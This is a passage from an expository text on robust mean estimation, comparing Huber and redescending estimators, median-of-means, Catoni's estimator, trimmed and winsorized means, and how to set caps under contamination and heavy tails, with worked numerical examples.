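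A redescending estimator depends heavily on the estimated spread of the data, as well as on its starting point. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) restates Huber's 1984 result that redescending estimators have a breakdown point of one half if their loss keeps growing with distance. The biweight's loss levels off, so the good observations lose their influence on the estimate once it has moved far enough away from them. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) shows that such an estimator tolerates more outliers when the analyst overestimates the spread and can lose its protection when the analyst underestimates it.

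Suppose several identical bad values are added far from the nine good values in the example. With c = 6.95, it takes nine bad values, as many as there are good ones, before the total loss is lower at the bad cluster than at the good one. If the analyst had underestimated the spread and set c at 1.5, four would be enough. Huber's estimator with any fixed cap would still withstand eight. Huber's loss is therefore the safer default for most purposes. A redescending loss makes sense as a second step, starting from a Huber or median estimate, when gross errors are common and the spread is well estimated.

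### Bad values on the same side

Huber's theorem compares variances only for symmetric contamination, where errors above the centre balance errors below it, as Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) point out in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. This restriction matters a great deal in practice, because an adversary has no reason to balance the errors and a faulty instrument may always read too high.

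If all the bad values lie on one side, each pulls the estimate in the same direction with force τ. When ε = 10% of a large Gaussian sample lies far above the rest and the cap is the usual 1.345, the estimate has to be about 0.18 standard deviations too high before the good observations balance that pull. The median is off by only 0.14, and Huber proved that no estimator that shifts with its data has a smaller worst-case bias. Minimizing bias therefore requires the lowest possible cap, which gives the median, even though a moderate cap protects better against variance.

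This bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so confidence intervals narrow around the wrong value and become less likely to contain the true centre. Fraiman and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, placed the bad values four standard deviations above the centre, and computed the standard 95% interval around Huber's estimate. With 10% contamination, the interval contained the true centre in 91% of samples of 20 observations, 67% of samples of 100 and 39% of samples of 200. With 20% contamination and 200 observations, almost no interval contained it.

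The same researchers then looked for the estimator with the shortest intervals that remain valid under one-sided contamination. In every case they examined, Huber's ψ with a lower cap than usual was almost indistinguishable from the optimum, and larger samples required a still lower cap. One-sided contamination is therefore a reason to change the usual cap and intervals, but not the form of the estimator. An analyst who fears one-sided errors needs an interval that includes an allowance for bias, which requires a value for ε.

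### Capping by length

One-sided pulls on the estimate do more damage when each observation has many coordinates. The natural extension of Huber's estimator takes the vector from the estimate to each observation and, if it is longer than τ, shortens it to length τ without changing its direction. Training algorithms apply the same operation to gradients.

In the previous section's example, there are 1,000 coordinates, 10% of the observations are bad, and a genuine observation typically lies 31.6 from the centre. If the bad observations lie very far away in the same direction, each pulls the estimate that way with force τ, the cap. When the cap is above 31.6, most good observations count in full, and the error is about 0.1 × τ/0.9, which is 7.0 for a cap of twice the typical distance. Lowering the cap to 31.6 reduces the error to 3.5. Lowering it further doesn't help, because it then reduces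 the pull of good observations as much as that of bad ones. The filter's guaranteed error for this example was about 0.5.

Mathieu proves that no choice of cap stops the error from growing with dimension. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, and for any bounded function ψ that increases with length as Huber's does, some contamination produces an error of at least σε√(d − 2)/12 when the contaminated fraction ε is small. The best possible error is of order σε. Capping limits the influence of each observation but doesn't account for whether many observations deviate in the same direction, which the filter checks.

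Mathieu also gives the best reply in defence of capping. The paper analyses capped estimators for finite samples under strong contamination in a Hilbert space, which covers vectors of finite or infinite dimension. The central step shows that the estimate's error is, up to constants, no larger than the length of the average capped arrow drawn from the target. Since no capped arrow is longer than τ, standard results on sums of bounded quantities control the error. When the cap is large enough and at most 1/32 of the sample is bad, the corrupted observations add at most 8τε to the error.

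That term is loose. For 1,000 coordinates, ε = 1% and a cap of 89.4, which is high enough for the theorem, the term allows an error of 7.2, but distant outliers in a common direction would cause an error of only about 0.9. The term is still useful because it shows that the dimension increases the harm from corruption only through the cap. If there is no corruption and the data satisfy a condition slightly stronger than finite variance, a suitable cap gives the sub-Gaussian rate in any dimension, except at extremely small failure probabilities. In the example's units, the error is then of order √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n), as for the mean of Gaussian data.

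The method also takes little computation. Each round computes one distance per observation and one weighted mean, whereas a filter has to find the direction of largest variance. In Mathieu's experiments with 1,000 observations in 100 dimensions, capped estimators had smaller errors than the geometric median on skewed, heavy-tailed data, including a dataset with two grossly corrupted observations. Those two were only 0.2% of the dataset, so the results are weak evidence of how capping handles larger shares of bad data. The experiments also left out the newer high-dimensional methods, which Mathieu considered too slow or too hard to implement. Capping by length therefore suits data where gross errors are rare or the dimension is low, but not data where many bad observations may point the same way.

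### Small changes to every record

Some attackers can alter every observation in a database but must keep their changes small enough to escape notice. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, Lai and Bayraktar model such an attacker by setting a limit η on the typical size of the changes. They define the adversarial influence function as the largest shift in the estimate per unit of η, for very small η.

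By this measure the mean is the most robust estimator of location. If η limits the root-mean-square change, the attacker's best plan against the mean is to raise every value by η. This raises the mean by η, so its score is 1. No M-estimator of location scores lower. Huber's estimator scores √(1/β), where β is the share of observations inside the cap. In the ten-number sample, β is 0.8 and the score is 1.12. The attacker gains nothing from altering the 8 or the 60, because their pulls are already at the cap, and so uses the whole allowance on the other eight values. A trimmed mean that deletes the 8 and the 60 has the same score for the same reason. The median of 101 values scores about 10, because the attacker can concentrate on the middle value.

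Limiting the influence of extreme values makes an estimate more sensitive to the ordinary ones. The effect is small at the usual cap, since 82% of clean Gaussian data lie inside it and the score is 1.10. Lai and Bayraktar derive the estimators that minimise this sensitivity for a given limit on the largest ordinary influence. On unbounded data such as the Gaussian or the exponential, these estimators too have a ψ that levels off in the tails.

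### Skewed data

Most of the figures in favour of capping assume that the good data are symmetric. The capped residuals on the two sides then cancel at the true mean, whatever the cap, but with skewed data they do not. Suppose the insurer's large claims are real and the true mean is 299. With a cap of 400, Huber's estimate for a very large file is 104. That is 195 too low per claim even though the insurer kept every record, and only slightly better than deleting the large claims, which makes the estimate 199 too low.

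Mathieu bounds this bias separately from the random error. When the variance is finite and the cap is already large relative to the spread, doubling the cap halves the bound. An insurer who believes the large claims are genuine can therefore approach the true mean by raising the cap as the number of claims grows, but this also gives any mistyped claim more influence.

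## The case for treating extreme values as genuine data

Statisticians who regard extreme values as genuine raise the cap in this way as the data accumulate. In their view, nobody has tampered with the insurer's file, so nothing needs to be removed, and the rare large claims help determine the mean. They aim to estimate that mean reliably from a sample that may, by chance, contain too many or too few large claims.

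Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, warned that this question "should not be confused with robust statistics". Robust statistics assumes that the data lie close to a known model and often replaces the mean with another measure of the centre, whereas Catoni wanted to estimate the mean itself. Catoni's estimator also limits the influence of large values, but the limit depends on the sample size and starts much further out than a robust statistician would choose for a contaminated Gaussian sample.

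### Rare samples with large errors

Catoni points out that no estimator has a lower worst-case average squared error than the sample mean in any model that includes the Gaussian distributions. The argument against the sample mean concerns rare but large errors. If the analyst knows only that the standard deviation is σ, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the sample mean's error is at most σ/√(nδ) with probability 1 − δ. The best estimators achieve the sub-Gaussian rate, of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n). With n = 10,000, σ = 1 and δ at one in a million, the sample mean's bound is 10, while the sub-Gaussian rate is about 0.04 times a constant.

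A sharper inequality would not solve the sample mean's problem, as an example of Catoni's shows. Suppose each observation is 100,000 or −100,000, each with probability one in twenty billion, and is otherwise zero. The distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one in a million samples of 10,000 observations contains a non-zero value, and the mean of that sample is 10 or −10.

Such samples matter little to an analyst who estimates a single mean at 95% confidence, but Catoni argues that analysts often compare many estimates and keep the best, so a rare error in any of them can decide the result. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 variables out of 100. To be 95% sure that the estimates for every choice are accurate, the analyst needs a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each. At that δ, the sub-Gaussian rate is only 0.06 times a constant, while the sample mean's bound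 is about 180,000.

### The median of block means

The simplest remedy is the median-of-means estimator. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) traces it to separate work on optimisation, random sampling and data sketching, the earliest from the 1980s. It has three steps.

1. Split the sample into K blocks of m = n/K observations each, without looking at the values.
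2. Average each block.
3. Report the median of the K averages.

In Catoni's example with 111 blocks, a value of 100,000 gives one block a mean of about 1,111. The other 110 block means are zero, so the median of all 111 is also zero.

The proof that this works for every distribution with a finite variance takes a few lines in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey. A block mean has standard deviation σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, and on average no more than a quarter of them miss. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events can stray from its expected value, puts the probability that half of them miss at no more than e^(−K/8). Setting this equal to δ gives

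K = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, and an error of at most 2σ√(K/n) = σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 18 blocks and makes every block smaller. If δ is one in a million and n = 10,000, the analyst needs 111 blocks of 90 observations, and the error bound is 0.21σ. The analyst can compute the estimate without knowing σ.

The method also works when the variance is infinite, but the error shrinks more slowly. If moments are finite only up to order 1.5, for example, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed when the variance is finite. Devroye and colleagues proved that no estimator can improve on this rate.

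For the insurer with 10,000 real claims and δ = 1%, the formula gives 37 blocks of about 270 claims. Each large claim adds about 74 to its block's mean, and the median block almost always contains two or three of them, so the estimate is almost always 247 or 321, compared with a true mean of 299. The blocks have to be long enough for most of them to contain at least one of the rare large claims. With 370 blocks of 27 claims, about three quarters would contain none, and the estimate would be 100, the same as if the insurer had deleted the large claims.

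### A cap that grows with the sample

Catoni's estimator solves the same kind of equation as Huber's. It finds the value θ at which the pulls ψ(α(x − θ)) of all the observations x add up to zero, where

ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for u ≥ 0, and ψ(−u) = −ψ(u).

Near zero, ψ(u) is almost equal to u, so ordinary observations count almost in full. For large u, it grows only logarithmically. The curve starts to bend at a distance of 1/α, or roughly σ√(n/(2 log(2/δ))), which doubles whenever the sample size quadruples. With n = 10,000 and δ at one in a million, this distance is about 19 standard deviations. An observation that far out keeps 92% of its influence, compared with 7% under Huber's usual cap. In the insurer's file, with δ = 1%, a claim of 20,000 keeps about 99%.

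The logarithm makes the proof work because it keeps the exponential of ψ(u) from exceeding 1 + u + u²/2, whose average depends only on the mean and the variance. This bounds the average exponential of the total pull without any assumption about higher moments, whereas the average exponential of the plain sum may be infinite when observations are heavy-tailed. Markov's inequality then gives an error bound that grows with √log(1/δ).

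The table gives the resulting guarantees for n = 10,000 and σ = 1. The last column is a benchmark that no estimator can beat if the class of possible distributions includes the Gaussians.

| δ | Sample mean, finite variance | Median-of-means | Catoni | Sample mean, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

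At δ = 1%, the sample mean has a better guarantee than median-of-means. Catoni's estimator beats both in every row, and its advantage does not depend on contrived distributions. In Catoni's experiments on mixtures of two or three Gaussians, with samples of 100 to 2,000 observations, the estimator's confidence intervals could be more than 25% narrower than the sample mean's.

α depends on the variance, which the analyst seldom knows. An upper bound on the variance also works, but it gives a wider guarantee. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, removed the requirement with an estimator that doesn't need the variance and whose error approaches σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) whenever the variance is finite. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, note that this guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows,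 whereas Catoni's holds for every n above 2 log(2/δ). They also used convex optimisation to search for the best possible ψ, and found functions of Catoni's general shape. With the best of these, the probability of overshooting the mean by more than Δ is at most (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2). For the last row of the table this again gives 0.054, almost no improvement on Catoni's estimator.

### Many dimensions

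When each observation has d coordinates, the benchmark is again the sample mean of Gaussian data. Write Tr(Σ) for the sum of the coordinates' variances and λ for the largest variance in any direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Gaussian sample mean lies within

√(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(2λ log(1/δ)/n)

of the truth. The allowance for rare events depends on one direction only, however many there are. Take 1,000 independent coordinates with variance 1, n = 10,000 and δ at one in a million. The typical error is then 0.32 and the allowance adds 0.05. For heavy-tailed data, the sample mean guarantees only √(Tr(Σ)/(nδ)), which is 316.

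Applying median-of-means to each coordinate is enough if the analyst cares about the error in the worst coordinate and not the total distance. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under ℓp Norms* (2026) analyses this approach, giving each coordinate a failure probability of δ/d so that all d bounds hold at once. In the example, that replaces a logarithm of 13.8 with one of 20.7. For the total distance, the geometric median of the block means works better, but its bound is of order √(Tr(Σ) log(1/δ)/n), which is 1.2 times a constant in the example. Hopkins (2018), in *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time*, explains that a better analysis would not help because this kind of median needs most block means to be close to the truth in every direction at once, so the allowance for rare events grows with the dimension.

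*Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017) introduced the first estimator to match the form of the Gaussian bound assuming only a finite covariance matrix. The estimator compares candidate points in pairs, and one point defeats another if it is nearer to the means of more than half of the blocks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean defeats every point beyond a certain distance r, which has the Gaussian form up to constants. The estimate is the point for which the rivals it fails to defeat occupy the smallest region. Different comparisons can rely on different majorities of blocks, so log(1/δ) does not multiply Tr(Σ) in the bound.

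The constants in that proof are so large that the guarantee in the example is 253, hardly better than the sample mean's 316. Lugosi and Mendelson chose the constants to keep the proof easy to follow and expected others to improve them. The theorem establishes how the error depends on δ and the dimension, but it does not give a usable interval at this sample size.

Computation was a further obstacle, because the obvious way to check even one candidate examines a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. Hopkins found the first polynomial-time algorithm. It looks for a point that lies within r of a median of the block means along every direction. Two such points are at most 2r apart, because both lie within r of the same median along the line that joins them. Any such point is therefore within 2r of the true mean, provided the true mean also qualifies. Hopkins replaced the search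 over directions with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time. With high probability, a solution certifies that the true mean qualifies, and a second program finds a point close to every point that can be certified in this way. The running time is of order nd plus an unspecified power of d log(1/δ). *Fast Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (2019) reduced this to order n⁴ + n²d with a simpler analysis.

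### Outliers and informative data

The methods so far assume that every record is genuine. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, relax this by dividing the data into outliers and "informative" records, without the analyst knowing which are which. They assume nothing about the outliers, which may depend on one another and on the rest of the data, or come from an adversary. The informative records must be independent, but they need not share a distribution, as long as their means and variances are close enough to those of the distribution of interest for the learning task. These conditions are weak enough to allow heavy tails.

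Lecué and Lerasle point out that unusual records are sometimes the ones people most want to find, such as frauds or tumours in medical images. They consider it dangerous to clean a dataset before learning from it, partly because deleting genuine extreme values biases the estimate. A record can also be ordinary for one prediction task and extreme for another, so analysts cannot decide which records to delete without considering the task.

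Median-of-means suits this framework because each outlier falls into only one block. If there are K blocks and fewer than K/2 outliers, most blocks contain only informative data. The median of the block means then lies between the smallest and largest means of those blocks, whatever values the outliers take. With 111 blocks, 55 outliers cannot push the estimate outside that range, but 56 outliers in different blocks can push it to any value.

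The guarantee weakens well before that point. Suppose 20 of the 111 blocks contain an outlier. The median then misses by more than 0.21σ only if at least 36 of the 91 clean blocks also miss. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that at 2%, compared with less than one in a million without outliers. An analyst who expects outliers must therefore use more blocks than δ alone requires. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020) show in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* that the error is then roughly that of a single clean block. If 1% of 10,000 records are wrong, K must exceed 200, so each block has fewer than 50 records and a clean block mean is typically off by at least 0.14σ. With a million records and the same 1% wrong, each block must still have fewer than 50 records, so the error is no smaller. The method can in principle handle any share of outliers below one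 half, but the constants in the bound grow without limit as the share approaches one half.

Lecué and Lerasle extended the idea from means to regression. To compare two candidate predictors, they compute the difference between their average squared errors in each block and take the median of these differences. Their algorithm finds the block with the median difference, updates both predictors using that block alone, reshuffles the data into new blocks and repeats. The procedure flags records that rarely end up in the median block as likely outliers, without deleting any beforehand.

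They tested the approach on the LASSO, a form of linear regression that favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. A single outlier can ruin the ordinary version. *Learning from MOM's principles* (2017) shows that the squared error of the block version is at most, up to constant factors, the larger of the best rate possible on clean data and the number of outliers divided by the number of observations. With 1,000 possible inputs of which 10 matter, outliers don't change the bound's order of magnitude until their number exceeds some multiple of 56. This threshold stays the same as the dataset grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the data.

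### Choosing δ in advance

Both median-of-means and Catoni's estimator require the analyst to choose δ in advance, so two analysts with the same data and different values of δ will report different means. Devroye and colleagues proved that this dependence on δ is unavoidable if the variance is finite but otherwise unknown. For example, a record of rare events over many days might have an expected total of either 1 or 10. An observed total of 10 is ordinary if the expected total is 10, but has a probability of one in ten million if it is 1. Given the total, the events are spread over the days in the same way in both cases, so their timing doesn't help distinguish them. An estimator that does well on ordinary samples must therefore return about 10, which is badly wrong in the rare case where the expected total is 1. With larger totals, the error in the rare case exceeds any fixed multiple of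 the sub-Gaussian rate.

A little extra knowledge of the distribution removes the difficulty. If the analyst knows the variance to within a constant factor, one estimator can serve a wide range of δ. If the third moment is finite, Lugosi and Mendelson's survey shows that K can be a suitable multiple of √n, whatever the value of δ. Even without a sub-Gaussian guarantee, the loss of precision may be modest. Catoni gives a version for known variance in which α does not depend on δ, and when δ is one in a million its bound is 0.11σ instead of 0.054σ. The objection is therefore serious in theory but should rarely decide which method an analyst uses.

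### The precision that blocks lose

Median-of-means is less precise than the sample mean on ordinary samples. When the blocks are long, their means are nearly Gaussian, so taking the median loses as much precision as it does with Gaussian data, and the analyst needs about 57% more observations to match the sample mean. In the insurer's file of 10,000 real claims, the error of median-of-means was 22 or 52, while the sample mean's typical error is 20. Such a file contains about 100 large claims, enough to make the sample mean reliable. Median-of-means is worth using when the values that matter are so rare that a sample may contain only one or two.

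Median-of-means loses accuracy because it splits the data into disjoint blocks, not because it treats extreme values as genuine. Catoni's estimator and Lee and Valiant's avoid this loss, and *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (2022) proposes using overlapping groups of observations to recover the accuracy that median-of-means loses.

The independence assumption is harder to drop. One storm can produce many large claims in the same week, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply when claims from that storm fall in different blocks. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) extends median-of-means to series in which the dependence between observations weakens as the time between them grows.

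### Planted values

A guarantee for genuine draws does not cover values that someone has planted. Catoni's proof relies on very large values being rare when the variance is finite, but an adversary need not keep them rare. Catoni also allows a version of ψ that levels off completely. Suppose this version is tuned for a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and an adversary places 1% of a sample of 10,000 far out on one side. Even then, the estimate shifts by about 0.13σ, which is more than twice the guaranteed error of 0.054σ.

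Lecué and Lerasle's framework covers planted values but, unlike strong contamination, does not let the adversary choose which genuine records to overwrite. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, wrote that Hopkins's algorithm and its faster successor "are not expected to perform well under adversarial contamination". They proposed a capped form of the trimmed mean that handles both heavy tails and strong contamination, though its computing time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d.

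## How high the cap should be and what it costs

Huber's usual cap lies 1.345 standard deviations from the centre, while Catoni's curve only starts to bend at about 19 in a sample of 10,000. A lower cap limits the damage from wrong values but cuts into more of the genuine ones. An analyst whose data may contain both can work out the two losses and choose the cap that minimises their sum.

### Balancing the two losses

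Suppose the clean data have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a share ε of the sample may be corrupted, and the analyst caps every observation's distance from μ at τ. In practice, the analyst uses a rough estimate of μ, such as the median.

Capping moves a genuine observation x beyond the cap by |x − μ| − τ. This is less than |x − μ|, which is itself less than (x − μ)²/τ because |x − μ| exceeds τ. The average of (x − μ)² is σ², so capping shifts the clean mean by at most σ²/τ. A bad observation lies at most τ from μ after capping, so a share ε of them shifts the mean by at most ετ. Together,

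error ≤ σ²/τ + ετ.

The derivative, −σ²/τ² + ε, is zero at τ = σ/√ε. The two terms are then equal and add up to 2σ√ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the best cap is 10:

| Cap τ | Clean tail lost, σ²/τ | Shift from bad data, ετ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Halving or doubling the best cap raises the total by only a quarter. But the total is large compared with the sampling error for 10,000 clean observations, which is 0.01. The sampling error is 0.2 for a sample of 25, and in larger samples contamination is the larger problem. Even one bad record in 10,000 gives a bound of 0.02, twice the sampling error for a sample of that size.

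These figures are for the worst case, in which the bad values lie on the opposite side from the clean tail and the two losses add up. Otherwise the losses partly cancel. A finer calculation replaces σ²/τ with σ²/(4τ), which halves both the best cap and the total loss. However, a strong adversary can do more damage by replacing a genuine value at one cap with a false one at the other, a change of 2τ. None of these adjustments changes the dependence on √ε.

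Catoni's limit follows the same formula, with 2 log(2/δ)/n in place of ε. That quantity shrinks as the sample grows and ε does not, so only Catoni's limit rises with the sample size.

### Lighter and heavier tails

The bound σ²/τ uses only the variance, and the loss is smaller when large values are rarer. Suppose the probability that a clean observation exceeds the mean by more than u is u^(−q), for u of at least 1. The average excess over the cap is the integral of this probability from τ upwards, τ^(1−q)/(q − 1). Adding ετ and minimising gives

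τ = ε^(−1/q), with a total of q/(q − 1) × ε^(1−1/q).

For ε = 1%, q = 2 gives the same cap of 10 and total of 0.2 as before. With q = 4, the cap falls to 3.2 and the total to 0.04. With q = 1.5, where the variance is infinite, the cap rises to 21.5 and the total to 0.65. As q grows, the total approaches ε.

The rule behind these formulas is that the cap should be set where the share of clean data beyond it equals ε. Raising the cap slightly restores that amount to every genuine observation beyond it but lets every bad one add the same amount, so it helps only while the genuine observations beyond the cap outnumber the bad ones. For Gaussian data and ε = 1%, the best cap is 2.33 standard deviations, and the total is 0.027. An analyst can apply the rule without knowing σ or q, by counting in from the ends of the sorted sample.

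The amount of trimming can be set by a count in the same way. In their 2025 paper on the trimmed mean, Oliveira and colleagues delete εn + log(4/δ) values from each end, rounding as needed, which is 106 out of 10,000 when ε and δ are both 1%. They prove that the contamination error is then of order ε^(1−1/p) whenever the clean data have a finite moment of order p. The count does not depend on p, so the analyst need not know how heavy the tails are.

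### Why no method can do better

Lugosi and Mendelson show that an adversary can do nearly all the possible damage just by lowering the largest values. Let M be the level that a clean observation exceeds with probability ε/2. In a large sample of n observations, very likely no more than 3εn/4 lie above M, which is fewer than the εn the adversary may change. The adversary lowers each of them to M and changes nothing else.

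The result looks exactly like an uncontaminated sample from a second distribution that never produces values above M. Any method must therefore misestimate one of the two means by at least half the difference between them.

To see how large that difference can be, take a random variable that equals 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε or −σ/√ε with probability ε/2 each. Its standard deviation is σ. For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the rare values are 10 and −10, which is where the simple calculation put the cap. An adversary who changes every 10 to 0 moves the mean from 0 to −0.05, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.025. The best cap guarantees an error of at most 0.2, or 0.1 by the finer calculation. The lower bound and the guarantees all scale as σ√ε, so they differ only by a constant factor.

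*Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* proves the same limit with a pair of distributions much like the insurer's two worlds. One distribution always produces the same value, and the other produces a distant value with probability ε/2. In more than half of all samples, there are few enough distant values for the adversary to change them all to the common one.

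The insurance claims are close to the worst case for their variance, since losing the top 1% lowers the mean by 199 and σ√ε is about 198. The figures are close because no distribution with the same standard deviation has a top 1% that contributes more to its mean, measured from the centre.

If an insurer cannot find out whether the large claims are real, the best cap is 10,050, halfway between 100 and 20,000. The estimate from a very large file is then 199.5, which is 99.5 too low if the claims are real and 99.5 too high if they are errors. No method has a smaller worst-case error across these two cases. Deleting the claims or keeping them in full risks an error of 199.

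### Limits taken from half the data

Lugosi and Mendelson's one-dimensional estimator finds its caps without knowing σ:

1. Split the data into two halves of N observations each.
2. Compute the cut-off share, 8η + 12 log(4/δ)/N, where η is their symbol for ε.
3. Sort the first half and count in by the cut-off share from each end. The values found there are the lower and upper limits.
4. In the second half, replace any value beyond a limit with that limit, and average all N values.

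With 10,000 observations and both η and δ at 1%, the cut-off share is 8% + 1.4% = 9.4%. The limits are then roughly the 9th and 91st percentiles, so the method caps almost a fifth of the second half, far more than the 1% at each end that the simple rule suggests. The extra margin protects the limits from corruption. If an adversary puts all the corrupted observations in the first half, they make up 2% of it, and the share of clean data beyond each limit still stays between half and twice the cut-off share.

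Write c for the cut-off share. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

3E + 2σ√(log(4/δ)/N),

where E is the amount that the most extreme share 2c of the clean data on one side contributes to the mean, measured from μ, taking whichever side contributes more. If only the variance is finite, Lugosi and Mendelson simplify this to 10σ√c. In the example the simplified bound is 3.1σ, about fifteen times what the best cap guarantees. The theorem therefore settles how the error scales with ε, n and δ, but it does not supply a usable margin of error at this sample size.

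Splitting the data keeps the proof short because the limits depend only on the first half. The capped clean values in the second half are therefore independent and bounded, and a standard inequality bounds the deviation of their average. The adversary can change at most 2ηN values in the second half and move each by no more than the distance between the limits. By Chebyshev's inequality, the limits lie within σ√(2/c) of the mean. When contamination is the main concern, counting in from the ends therefore gives a cap of order σ/√ε automatically.

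The proof also depends on capping values instead of deleting them. Raising an observation, or raising either limit, never lowers a capped average, and this lets Lugosi and Mendelson replace the estimated limits with fixed ones in their calculations. Deletion can lower the average when an observation rises, because a value that passes the upper limit is removed. Deletion also discards more of the clean tail. If the tail falls like u^(−q), deleting everything beyond a given level loses q times as much of the mean as capping at that level. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, note that the method, despite its authors' name for it, is "more properly called a 'Winsorized mean.'"

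### Capping, trimming and block medians compared

The choice between capping and deleting nevertheless affects only the constants. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, treat both as special cases of one formula:

estimate = κ + (1/n) × the sum of (x − κ) · w(α|x − κ|) over all observations x.

Here κ is a rough first estimate from separate data, such as a median, and w is a weight that starts at 1 and falls with distance from κ. For deletion, w drops to 0 at a distance of 1/α. For capping, it falls as 1/(α|x − κ|) beyond that distance. Lee and Valiant's estimator lowers the weight smoothly, as 1 − (α|x − κ|)², until it reaches zero. The analyst chooses α so that the total weight removed equals log(1/δ) + 1.5εn. Catão and colleagues prove that all three versions then achieve the best possible order of error.

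On clean data, this protection does very little harm to the estimate. With 10,000 observations and δ = 1%, the formula removes the weight of fewer than five observations if ε is zero, and of about 155 if ε is 1%. If the removed weight stays fixed while the sample grows, and the data have slightly more than a finite variance, the estimate becomes as precise as the sample mean. Huber's estimator with its usual cap never becomes that precise on Gaussian data, because it caps 18% of the observations however large the sample is.

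Oliveira and colleagues prove a stronger result for trimming. Under the same slightly stronger assumption, confidence intervals around the trimmed mean have nearly the Gaussian length, even at extremely high confidence levels. But they concede that some of their constants are too large to be practically meaningful. One theorem bounds the error by (1 + x)σ/√n, where x is about 3.5 for 99% confidence, but its conditions require tens of billions of observations even for Gaussian data. The older experiments they cite give better practical evidence for trimming. In a 1974 comparison, trimming usually beat winsorizing, and in a 1977 study of real datasets, deleting 10% of the observations from each end was often among the best methods.

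Block medians perform worse. On clean data, they need about 57% more observations than the sample mean for the same accuracy, and de Juan and Mazuelas found a further weakness under contamination. The table gives the order of the error, ignoring constants, that remains no matter how large the sample is, for σ = 1 and ε = 1%.

| Clean data | Best possible | Trimmed mean | Block medians |
|---|---|---|---|
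| Finite variance only | √ε = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tails no heavier than Gaussian, possibly skewed | ε√log(1/ε) = 0.021 | 0.021 | ε^(2/3) = 0.046 |
| Gaussian | ε = 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

The exponent 2/3 comes from a second trade-off, between two errors that depend on block size. With blocks of m observations, bad values contaminate up to a fraction εm of the blocks. Block means have a spread of σ/√m, so the median moves by about εm × σ/√m = εσ√m. Smaller blocks reduce this shift, but their means keep more of the data's skew, which moves their median away from the true mean by about σ/m. The two errors are equal when m = ε^(−2/3), or about 22 observations for ε = 1%.

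Gaussian data have no skew, so blocks of one observation, which give the ordinary median, work best. An analyst who chooses the block size for the finite-variance case gets an error of order √ε even on Gaussian data. The trimmed mean needs no such adjustment.

Minsker and Ndaoud (2021), in *Robust and efficient mean estimation*, keep the blocks but replace the median with an average that weights each block in inverse proportion to its standard deviation, or to a power of it. Suppose that 2,500 observations with standard deviation 1 form 100 blocks of 25, and that one value is wrong and equals 1,000. It raises its block's mean to about 40, but it also raises the block's standard deviation to about 196. The overall estimate moves by only 0.002, compared with 0.4 for the sample mean. A larger error would move it no further, so the weighting works like a cap. If the weights are inversely proportional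 to the squared standard deviation, the shift is about 0.00001 and shrinks as the error grows, as with a redescending estimator.

This estimator is as precise as the sample mean in large clean samples if the variance is finite and the number of blocks grows at a suitable rate. It also tolerates outliers in more than half of the blocks. In simulations with 2,500 skewed, heavy-tailed observations, Minsker and Ndaoud replaced up to 150 of them with the value 1,000. Both versions clearly beat block medians when there were outliers, and squared weights did better as the number of outliers grew.

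The insurer should avoid this method. In a file of 10,000 real claims split into 37 blocks, there is about a 92% chance that at least one block contains no large claim. All the claims in that block equal 100, so its standard deviation is zero and it receives all the weight. The estimate is then 100, the same as after deleting every large claim. Minsker and Ndaoud's guarantee does not rule this out, because it contains a constant that depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily bad.

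### Constraints, dimensions and higher moments

Knowing more about the mean reduces the sampling error but not the error from contamination. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* studies the case where the analyst knows that the mean lies in a certain set, for example because only s of its d coordinates are non-zero. In this example, with variance 1 in every direction, the best possible squared error is of order s log(1 + d/(2s))/n or ε, whichever is larger. For 10 non-zero coordinates out of 1,000 and 10,000 observations, the sampling part of the error after taking square roots is about 0.06, compared with 0.32 without the constraint. The contamination part is 0.1 for ε = 1% in both cases.

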